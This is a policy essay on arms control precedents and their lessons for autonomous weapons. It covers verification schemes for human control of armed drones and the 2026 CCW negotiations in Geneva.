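| Mine convention, 1907 | How navies used contact mines | After one large war | Most naval powers, but not Russia | Little restraint in either world war |
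| Gas protocol, 1925 | Use of chemical and biological weapons | After wide use of gas | Most major powers, though the United States waited until 1975 | Mostly held between armies that could retaliate |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Attacks on merchant ships without warning | After wide use | All the main naval powers | Collapsed soon after war began |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Development and possession | After limited use | Nearly every state | Little known use, but a huge secret Soviet programme |
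| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Development, possession and use | After wide use | Nearly every state | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria still used gas |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use of lasers designed to blind permanently | Before armies adopted them | More than 100 states, including the United States, Russia and China | Armies have not adopted them |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Possession and use | After decades of use | More than 160 states, but not the United States, Russia or China | Members destroyed over 53 million mines; five have since left |
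| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Possession and use | After decades of use | More than 110 states, but not the United States, Russia or China | No member had used them by 2022; one has since left |

These cases don't clearly show that banning a weapon early works better. The delegates of 1899 banned bombing from the air before anyone knew what aircraft could do, and a German airship bombed Liège a month after the First World War started. The early ban on blinding lasers has lasted. CNAS gives reasons to expect either result. Armies give up a weapon more easily if they don't yet depend on it, but they may refuse to give it up while its value is unknown.

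Gas is the best case for comparison because states tried to restrict it three times. The 1899 declaration banned only projectiles that spread gas. In April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that this was legal because it had fired no projectile. By the end of the war, both sides had stopped pretending to obey the declaration.

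The 1925 protocol removed the loophole by banning the use of gas altogether. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so they had promised only not to use it first. That limited promise held for most of the Second World War. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, and none used it on the battlefield to any significant extent. Japan did use gas against China, which had no gas to retaliate with.

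Retaliation seems to have mattered more than the law. The political scientist James Morrow studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. He concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare", as quoted in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. In his account, treaties still helped by making clear what each side expected of the other.

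Inspectors played a small part in most of these cases. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major agreements outside nuclear arms control have required verification since the Second World War: the 1993 chemical weapons treaty and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since collapsed. The 1972 biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was expanding its secret programme when it signed.

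### Leaving the mine ban

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Lithuania had left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

All five governments gave the threat from Russia as their reason. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said in March 2025 that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Russia never joined either treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine, so a treaty member that it invaded would have fewer kinds of weapon to fight with than Russia. Finland has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and a large reserve army, and mines could slow an invasion while the reservists mobilise.

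Ukraine could not leave so easily, because under the treaty a withdrawal announced during a war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, and other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

Critics of arms control could reasonably say that the mine ban restrained countries only while they had no need of mines. Finland and Ukraine both suggested in 2014 that they might withdraw from it. In their 2022 CNAS survey, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth warned that other countries might look at Ukraine and wonder whether international goodwill was worth giving up a useful weapon.

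But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. The countries that left also followed the treaty's rules and gave six months' notice. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and would need time to replace them, so the ban still limited it for a while after it left. A ban on autonomous weapons might lose its effect much faster, since a government could restore a forbidden function by reinstalling software.

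### When do states want a rule, and when can they keep it?

Scharre and Lamberth explain this record by how much states want a rule (its desirability) and whether they could keep it (its feasibility). Desirability usually depends more on a weapon's military value than on its horror. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them consider them too useful to give up.

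To keep a rule, states need a clear line between what they may and may not do. They must also be able to obey the rule in combat and see whether others are obeying it. A rule is easier to agree on and keep the fewer states must take part.

The ban on blinding lasers does well on most of these points. Many people find deliberate blinding repugnant, although Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is hard to say why it is worse than killing. Armies give up little under the ban because they may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind a soldier only for a short time. The ban is also easy to obey. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, so a range-finder that damages someone's eyes by accident is still legal. Because the rule depends on the designer's purpose, the negotiators did not have to predict how powerful future lasers would be.

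The submarine rules failed mainly because they were not feasible to follow. States had good reason to want them, because the sinking of the *Lusitania* in 1915 had killed more than 1,000 passengers. The rules were also reasonably clear. A submarine had to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. At the start of both world wars, Germany ordered its submarines to comply.

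A submarine was safe only while hidden, but it had to surface to give a warning, and a merchant ship could then ram it or fire on it. It also had no room for the crew of the ship it sank. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. By 1939 the merchant ships also had radios and could report a submarine's position to warships. Germany relaxed its orders to submarines within weeks of the war's start. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

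A rule is also hard to keep if someone can break it by accident. Britain and Germany both tried at first to avoid bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and neither side tried to hold back again. A navigation error could not start gas warfare, and governments could keep their gas in guarded depots far from the front.

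The two questions describe past cases well, but they are harder to use for prediction. Historians can tell that submarines had great military value partly because navies refused to give them up. If analysts judge a weapon's value by whether states kept it, no case can prove the theory wrong. In 1997 a forecaster who knew that dozens of armies relied on mines might have expected few of their governments to join a ban.

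The framework works better if it treats a weapon's value as a judgment that each state makes for itself and can revise. Finland saw little value in mines when it joined the ban in 2012, but much more after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The survey warned of withdrawals three years before the five countries gave notice, which is the best evidence that the framework can make correct predictions.

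### Two possible bans on autonomous weapons

Horror is probably the factor that would most favor a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because many people find it repugnant for a machine to pick out a human being to kill. Software may also fail to tell a soldier from a farmer, or to notice that a soldier is trying to surrender.

Autonomous weapons that target people have had less military value than those that attack missiles or vehicles. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to a missile, while a drone pilot usually has time to look at a soldier on foot and decide whether to attack. Jamming reduces that advantage when it cuts the pilot's link to the drone. Both armies in Ukraine use small drones to chase individual soldiers, so armies may soon want autonomous weapons that target people more than they do now.

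The mine treaty bans mines that explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" but allows mines that vehicles set off, even though those also kill people. A new treaty could likewise ban weapons whose software searches for human bodies and allow those that search for tanks. This would give some protection to people on foot but none to tank crews.

Accidents would make this rule harder to uphold. A drone that is allowed to hunt vehicles might mistake a man pushing a cart for a motorcycle, and the other side could not tell whether this was an error or a deliberate breach. The rule would be easier to uphold if armies kept no weapons able to search for people, but they would still have to trust each other's software. Many countries would also need to join, because these drones are cheap.

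The likely result is a treaty like the mine ban. Most of its many members would be countries that don't expect to need the weapon, several leading military powers would stay out, and some members would leave when they felt threatened. Such a treaty would still be worth having. Destroying 53 million mines has surely saved many lives, and the mine ban has influenced some countries that never joined. In 2014, for example, the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, although later administrations have changed that policy.

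A ban on all autonomy in weapons would do badly on almost every count. It would prohibit the automatic guns that protect warships, which few people find horrible and no navy would willingly give up. States would also have to agree on what autonomy means. Scharre and Lamberth compare a rule of "no AI" in war to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without any product of industrialisation, including troop trains. A rule of "no autonomy" is narrower, but it could still cover a torpedo that homes in on propeller noise.

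Humanitarian rules have sometimes favoured autonomy. The 2008 treaty bans most cluster munitions because they scatter bomblets over a wide area and many fail to explode, leaving them for civilians to find later. But it exempts a munition with fewer than ten heavy submunitions if each one can disable itself and can "detect and engage a single target object". Australia insisted on wording that allowed it to keep artillery shells of this type, which each release two submunitions that find tanks with their own sensors. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw these munitions, which the negotiators accepted as safer for civilians partly because they detect targets automatically.

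### How much can the precedents prove?

Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successful rules cover weapons that were not very useful. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonets in the First World War after hearing that the enemy tortured soldiers caught with them. It lost little, since an ordinary bayonet would do. Such a case doesn't show that states would give up a weapon they need.

The overall success rate of past bans can be a poor guide to whether a new one will hold. Suppose that, of 20 bans, ten covered weapons that armies would have ignored anyway and ten covered weapons that armies wanted. If all of the first ten held and two of the others did, the overall success rate would be 60%, but a new ban on a wanted weapon would have only a 20% chance of holding. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because it is hard to say what armies would have done without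 a ban.

The same problem affects the advice to prefer simple, total bans. The survey's summary table lists three attempts to regulate how states used a weapon without banning it. It rates the rules on submarines and landmines as failures and those on incendiary weapons as a mixed success. Total bans have a better record in the table, and the survey suggests that a full ban on submarines or military aircraft might have worked where partial rules failed.

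States accept total bans most readily on weapons they value little and insist on partial rules for the ones they want to keep, so partial rules tend to cover the weapons that are harder to restrict. Britain proposed a full ban on submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, and France and other countries refused. A simple rule is probably easier to keep once states have accepted it, as the history of poison gas suggests, but it is doubtful that simplicity makes them more willing to accept it.

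The record is also distorted because people forget both failures and successes. Leading military powers met to discuss arms control in at least 17 years between 1874 and 1938, and many of those meetings are now obscure because they produced nothing. The survey's table of past attempts leaves out the 1907 mine convention, although it is the nearest precedent for a weapon that attacks without a human decision. People remember spectacular failures such as the medieval Church's ban on crossbows, but hardly anyone has heard of the 1980 ban on weapons that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect, which armies have obeyed without fuss.

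The most informative precedents for autonomous weapons are cases in which states gave up something useful. Gas was useful even against soldiers with protective equipment, because masks make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight. Mines are useful enough that five countries have left the ban to get them back. Restraint depended on the enemy being able to retaliate in the case of gas and on the lack of a nearby threat in the case of mines, and these conditions may not last.

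### Rules that took away speed

None of these nine rules clearly restrained a weapon whose main advantage was speed. States wanted mines because they keep working after the soldiers leave, submarines because they are hard to see, and aircraft because they can fly over an army. Lasers reach their targets almost instantly, but the 1995 ban did not limit that speed, because it still allowed dazzlers, which are just as fast. The INF Treaty, which is not one of the nine, removed missiles with short flight times, though both sides kept other ways to hit the same targets.

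The submarine rules come closest, because they required a pause during the attack. The captain had to stop the merchant ship, check its papers and let the crew get away before he fired. If that took an hour, an aircraft based 200 kilometres away and flying at 300 kilometres an hour could arrive 20 minutes before he fired.

The rules came from an older practice among surface warships. A cruiser could wait beside a merchant ship for an hour in fair safety because the merchant ship could do it little harm, but the same wait could be fatal to a submarine. A required pause may therefore be workable for a drone pilot who has found a parked truck and has half a minute to check it, but not for a ship's crew with 15 seconds to stop a missile.

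One failed rule is weak evidence about whether arms control can work for weapons that leave little time for human decision. Even if two such rules had been tried and each had a 30% chance of success, there would be a 49% chance that both failed.

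## Can anyone check that a weapon is slow enough or under human control?

A rule that a weapon must not fire without a human decision is more useful if the other side can check that it is followed. This checking, called verification, became fairly reliable for nuclear missiles because inspectors had large objects to count. Drones may be harder to check, since a supervised drone could differ from an autonomous one by only a few lines of software.

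### What nuclear inspectors could count

The first nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites, which could photograph silos and half-built submarines, and on radars that followed missile tests. Later treaties made this monitoring easier. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the garages of its SS-25 mobile missiles, and crews then had six hours to bring the missiles outside, where a satellite could see them. START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, limited how often either side could hide the data that its missiles transmitted during tests.

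The INF Treaty also let inspectors in to watch crews burn, crush and blow up missiles. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and checked every departing load big enough to contain a banned missile. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists some of the precautions used in this kind of monitoring: the inspectors had their own power supply, the factory could have no open tunnels leading out, and the host had to announce the arrival of any helicopter or crane.

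The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector, as Fujimoto and Benz describe.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed.

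The study of nuclear verification found no known case in which the INF, START or New START systems missed a major violation. That is a good record, although it can't include violations nobody discovered.

Inspectors can also count some weapons that are dangerous because they are fast. In 2019 Russia showed American inspectors its Avangard, a hypersonic glider that New START covered because an ICBM launches it. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) mentions a proposal for a binding cap on each country's arsenal of such gliders. But inspectors can't certify how much warning a missile will give, because that also depends on where its launcher is, and many launchers move.

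### A switch that nobody can see

Suppose inspectors visit a base with 600 armed drones. Each has a camera, a computer and a radio, and its software requires an operator's approval before it attacks. The inspectors find nothing wrong and leave. Ten technicians then install a version without that requirement. At five minutes a drone, they finish in five hours, and the drones look the same as before.

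Gubrud and Altmann warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that converting a weapon to autonomous operation could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". Both are physicists who want a ban on autonomous weapons, so they had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty of verifying one. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann still thought it practically impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone could not attack by itself.

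### Inspectors who see too much

A government could in theory let inspectors watch its drones day and night. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that governments usually refuse such monitoring, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help defeat the country in a war.

Their model starts with a government that is tempted to cheat. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded, *k* the cost of trying, and *G* the gain from success. Let *S* be the reward that the agreement can offer for compliance, which the government loses if the programme succeeds or the other side detects it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the government complies if:

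**(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k***

If *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, a programme with a 10% chance of success per period requires a detection rate of at least 22%, and one with a 20% chance requires about 63%. Quick cheating therefore requires much closer monitoring, and a software update is one of the quickest ways to cheat.

The government being inspected can also accept only so much openness, because too much would tempt the other side to attack or to arm against the weaknesses it found. A deal is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected side can safely allow.

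Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had used earlier inspection teams to spy on Iraq and reportedly to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and security, the 2003 war would not have happened. That is too confident, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam anyway. But the case shows that a government may refuse inspections even when it is not hiding weapons.

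The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn about other weapons. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to visit American factories that worked on stealth aircraft. The two sides settled on continuous monitoring at one missile factory in each country, and the Americans devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

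Nobody has an equivalent sensor for targeting software. An inspector who read the program could learn which vehicles it recognises, from how far away, and what kind of camouflage defeats it. If a certain pattern of netting cut its success rate from 90% to 20%, an enemy who knew this could cheaply protect a whole army, and the inspection that confirmed the drones were legal would also have made them nearly useless.

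Secrecy can also be an excuse for rejecting a treaty. Altmann notes that opponents of arms control have sometimes claimed that a treaty was unverifiable so they could avoid arguing against it openly.

### Rules about what inspectors can see

One way to avoid the problem is to ban weapons regardless of their software. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person flies. The INF Treaty similarly banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, because a missile's size is easier to check than its warhead.

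Inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and the points where weapons attach. But around 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann accepts that they will not give them up soon. Small drones are also hard to check, because a soldier can tape a grenade to a camera drone after the inspectors leave. No treaty has tried this kind of limit on drones.

A more modest option would be to limit range and battery size. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and has power for 20 minutes can't attack anything more than 20 kilometres from its launch point, or anything at all an hour after launch, so its operator would have a better idea of what it might encounter. Inspectors could weigh the battery, but an army could fit a larger one in wartime, and checking the battery wouldn't show whether a person chooses the target.

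Altmann also proposes that states declare their remotely controlled weapons and let foreign observers watch exercises, as European states have done with tanks and artillery. Observers might notice drones that react faster than any operator could, or a swarm that splits into 50 groups when only five people are controlling it. A government could hide these abilities by running the exercise in supervised mode. It would have more trouble hiding a development programme, because an army that wants to rely on autonomous weapons has to test them extensively. Small tests and computer simulations would be much easier to conceal.

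Rules of behaviour may work better at sea. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* suggests rules for how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels, including a clear signal before they escalate. A nearby crew could see whether an uncrewed ship kept its distance without knowing how its software worked. A later software update could still change that behaviour without warning.

### Sealed records of who gave the order

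Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is to check human control after an attack. It would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what was on the screen, the operator's hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A standard program turns this record into a short code called a hash. Changing any part of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
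3. A "glass box" with a publicly known design stores the hash and the time of the order. It sends both to a second box on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fires.
4. International inspectors collect the hashes regularly, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the record of a disputed attack and check that it still produces the same hash.

This method would reveal whether someone had edited a record after the attack, or whether a weapon had fired before its operator gave the order. It also deals well with Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the army keeps its secrets until they have lost most of their military value. Altmann expects a delay of some months, probably not much more than a year.

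Inspectors could also check a random sample of recorded attacks. If 100 of an army's 10,000 recorded attacks lacked a proper order, a sample of 200 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

That calculation assumes that every attack leaves a record. A government could keep a second stock of drones without glass boxes, and their attacks would never enter the sample. It could also feed false video into the console before the system computed the hash. The hash would not reveal this, because it shows only that nobody has changed the record since. The government could also refuse to hand over the original record, and might well do so if it was losing a war.

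Drones that destroy themselves in an attack would also destroy their glass boxes. Altmann would have these drones send their data to the console beforehand, but jamming could prevent this. If a pilot marks a truck and the signal then fails, the console would show that the pilot approved an attack on that truck, but not whether the drone followed it or switched to another.

No state has tried the system. Armed forces already record many remote attacks, so the equipment should not be very expensive, but Altmann says it still needs development and a systematic study of how people might cheat. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together should persuade every member that cheating is not worth the risk. This seems optimistic, because a government that expects to win a war before anyone opens the records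 might still cheat.

### What an approval in two seconds proves

Suppose a drone destroys a truck, and the victim's government claims that no person chose the target. Inspectors obtain the record, and the hash matches. The software marked the truck at 14:03:07, the operator approved the attack at 14:03:09, and the drone fired at 14:03:10. The inspectors can say that an operator approved the attack before the drone fired, two seconds after the software marked the truck.

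The operator may have watched the truck for 20 minutes and waited for it to leave a village. Or the truck may have been the fortieth that the software had marked in an hour, and the operator may have approved them all. The time stamps would be the same in both cases. The video would show how long the truck had been on the screen, but not whether the operator understood what it was.

Inspectors could learn more from many approvals than from one. If an operator approved 400 targets in about two seconds each and rejected none, it would be hard to believe that the operator used much judgement. Armies could also insert a few false targets during training and count how many the operator rejects. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

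A treaty could require at least ten seconds between the software's suggestion and the operator's approval. Inspectors could easily check compliance, but the operator might not use the time to consider the suggestion. A ship's crew with 15 seconds to stop a missile could not safely obey the rule, and Gubrud and Altmann would exempt such defences if humans supervised them.

For other attacks, they propose a stricter standard. The commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, or else have to hold fire. This standard is closer to what most people mean by human control, but compliance is much harder to verify from a log.

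### Reading the code or locking it

Inspecting the software would be the most direct check, if states allowed it. An inspection could reveal an obvious setting that lets a drone attack without approval. It would work less well on the software that recognises targets, which may be a neural network. This kind of program learns from examples and stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for interpreting these networks can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

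Inspectors would also need to know whether someone had changed the program after they left. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* considers a device that would stay on the weapon and report every change. But an innocent update reported just before a war could look like preparation for a forbidden attack.

It also suggests storing the permitted program in hardware that nobody can rewrite. A drone could carry a chip that lets it attack only after it receives a digitally signed order. The chip could check a signature but not produce one, so the drone could not approve its own attack. Inspectors could examine the chip without learning how the drone recognises a tank, which makes this one of the more promising ideas. But a technician could bypass the chip or replace the circuit board, so inspectors would need seals and frequent visits. No arms control agreement has used such a chip in a weapon.

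Checks on chips look more practical for the largest AI models, which developers train on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The study of nuclear verification estimates that inspecting those centres could cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, once engineers develop secure ways to check the chips. A treaty could then require certain safety training for large models used in weapons, but it would not cover a drone that runs a small free program on a cheap computer.

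Enemies sometimes inspect each other's weapons without permission. Ukraine learned about the computer in Russia's V2U drone by recovering one. Inspectors may also be able to read the software from wreckage, unless it was encrypted or the explosion destroyed the memory. Examining recovered weapons may be the most realistic check during a war, but it can't reassure anyone before the weapons are used.

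### Missiles on land and missiles at sea

Some alert levels are easier to verify than drone software. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, inspectors can see that the missiles have no warheads and estimate how long it would take to put them back. A base with 50 missiles and two crews, each able to mount one warhead a day, would need 25 days. Inspectors who visited monthly might miss most of that work, but a sensor on the warhead store that reported every hour could give more than three weeks' warning before the whole base was ready.

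Procedures leave much less to inspect. A promise not to launch on warning concerns what a president would do in the few minutes after a warning, which no inspector can examine. The same is true of a promise to keep AI from influencing a launch decision.

Submarines at sea are even harder to check. A navy could remove parts from a submarine's missiles, but an inspector would have to know where the submarine was to confirm this. If an enemy also learned the location, it could sink the submarine.

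Inspectors could seal a submarine's missile tubes before it left port and check the seals when it returned. This would show whether the crew had opened the tubes during a ten-week patrol, but it could not reassure anyone during a crisis in the fifth week. This delay is less serious than it sounds, because submarines at sea have less reason to launch quickly than any other nuclear force.

### Treaties with few or no inspectors

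States have often made agreements without inspections. The 1972 agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles and missile defences relied on satellites and other national intelligence. The Soviet Union mostly kept to them, though it admitted in 1976 that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. In 1983 an American satellite found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials defended it for years, admitted in 1989 that it was a violation and then took it down.

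The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads had no verification of its own, yet the United States and Russia both reduced their forces. This is weak evidence that countries can rely on trust instead of verification, because START's inspectors kept working until 2009 and New START replaced the Moscow Treaty before the older treaty's limit took effect.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspectors either. They held back construction of large warships for more than a decade because spies and journalists could see a battleship being built. In 1932 the British Admiralty was confident that anyone would soon notice a ship far over the limit. Germany later agreed to a limit of 35,000 tons for battleships but built the *Bismarck* at more than 40,000, and British intelligence largely believed the lower figure Germany declared.

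Gubrud and Altmann point out that armies also respect several bans that have no compliance measures, such as the one on blinding lasers. Armies had little use for those weapons, though. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and ignored a treaty against them that had no inspectors. Autonomous drones are useful and easy to hide, so a ban that relied on trust would probably do worse than the missile agreements of 1972.

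Detecting a violation also helps only if somebody acts on it, as Fred Iklé argued in a 1961 article called *After Detection—What?* Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and American intelligence later found that Russia was testing a banned cruise missile. American officials said Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one, so that each test looked legal on its own. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and stayed in the treaty for another five years. NIPP (2026), from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiations.

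A country that caught its rival using autonomous drones could respond quickly by changing the software in its own drones. That threat might deter some cheating, as the fear of retaliation helped prevent gas attacks in the Second World War. But a government might also switch its drones to autonomous operation on suspicion alone, and its rival would have no quick way to prove the suspicion wrong.

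## What have states agreed on autonomous weapons, and what do they dispute?

Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

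In September 2026 the parties' experts agreed on what an autonomous weapon is and on some principles for using one. In November the parties could not agree to turn those principles into law.

### Thirty days of meetings

The parties created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2023 they told it to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the contents of a possible agreement but leave open whether it would be binding, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same text.

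Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a first draft in 2024 and kept revising it through 30 days of formal meetings. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to do so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

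On 4 September, the group's last day, the delegates were still negotiating that afternoon. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock" and meet again at 7.30 that evening. The delegates adopted the report by consensus that night.

States made concessions to reach consensus. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition, so the wording is approximate.

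### Any tank, or those six tanks

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *Rolling Text* (December 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description still applied if a person had set the kind of target beforehand.

Delegates had argued for years over how to describe autonomous weapons. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that they spent the last two days of one session on the description, including new wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on which functions were critical. Small changes in wording could affect which weapons are covered. For example, a definition that requires a weapon to identify its target could exclude a simple landmine, which explodes under whatever steps on it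 without identifying anything.

In den Bosch put two understandings on record just before the group adopted the final version. One was that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can hunt for tanks by itself would therefore seem to count even if its maker sold it as a piloted drone with a spare automatic mode. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, covers only lasers designed to blind.

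The other understanding concerned groups of targets. Suppose a scout sees six tanks parked in an orchard, and an officer sends drones to destroy those six. A person has chosen the targets, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition. The definition would apply if the officer sent the drones to destroy any tank in the valley, because the drones would select the targets.

It is a sensible line, but the two understandings are hard to reconcile. The drones in the orchard could also have searched for and attacked any tank in the valley, so they would count under the capability test. In den Bosch said that the provisions should be read together, which leaves much open to legal dispute.

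### Control, judgement and missing limits

The group's draft of July 2026 would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft also required "human judgement and control", listed four practical measures to achieve this, and called for tests in realistic and changing conditions.

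Some of this became weaker during the final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records in den Bosch's explanation for removing one paragraph. Some governments refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He also changed a duty to ensure understanding into a duty to ensure that the matter could be understood, reasoning that nobody can guarantee that a person has understood.

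By then delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment". The new word order may matter, because the phrase no longer specifies that the control must be human. Italy described the agreed control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", which would cover an operator who sets limits in the morning and does nothing afterwards.

In 2023 the experts had already recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation (Robotic Warfare Blog, 2023). But when in den Bosch summarised the final text for the preparatory meeting, he mentioned no maximum time, area or number of attacks. Drafts from 2025 had contained a firmer rule that autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC found that the rule had been dropped by July 2026.

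After the adoption, France said that a limit on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings was also missing. Without such a limit, a commander could restrict a drone to searching one valley for 20 minutes, and its software might extend the search because it had found nothing. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human control.

Governments also disagree about how much weight the surviving text has. Before adoption, Türkiye stated that wherever the text uses "must", it merely repeats obligations a state already has. Türkiye added that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control. A commentary from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, likewise concludes that the report "does little more than reiterate" existing law.

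### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The parties' five-yearly review conference ran from 16 November 2026 to early on 21 November. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. This effort fell short, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups had called for a binding protocol within a year. The United States had suggested taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines, according to KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

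The parties agreed that experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Campaigners mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction, and the United States also opposed binding rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could also be seen as falling short. Beatrice Fihn, who runs a group that campaigns for international law, said it put off a decision for another two years.

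Both descriptions are fair. The experts previously had to list elements and now have to produce an instrument, which is an advance. But Anews describes the instrument's subject as the application and implementation of existing humanitarian law, which suits the governments that want nothing beyond that. Decisions in 2028 will also still require consensus, so any government that objected to a binding treaty this time can object again.

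The conference's outcome looks odd beside the votes in New York, where the requests became more ambitious each year while support barely fell. In December 2024, a resolution mandating a meeting in New York to discuss the weapons passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In 2025, the UN General Assembly asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, voted for a resolution that called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement reported by Anews.

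But an instrument need not be a treaty, so the 163 votes overstate support for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the November conference. Even if all of those countries were parties, they would make up about three-quarters of the parties, well short of consensus.

### Is the existing law enough?

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to do them disproportionate harm. It also requires commanders to take feasible precautions. No state in the Geneva talks disputes that these rules apply to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether additional rules are needed.

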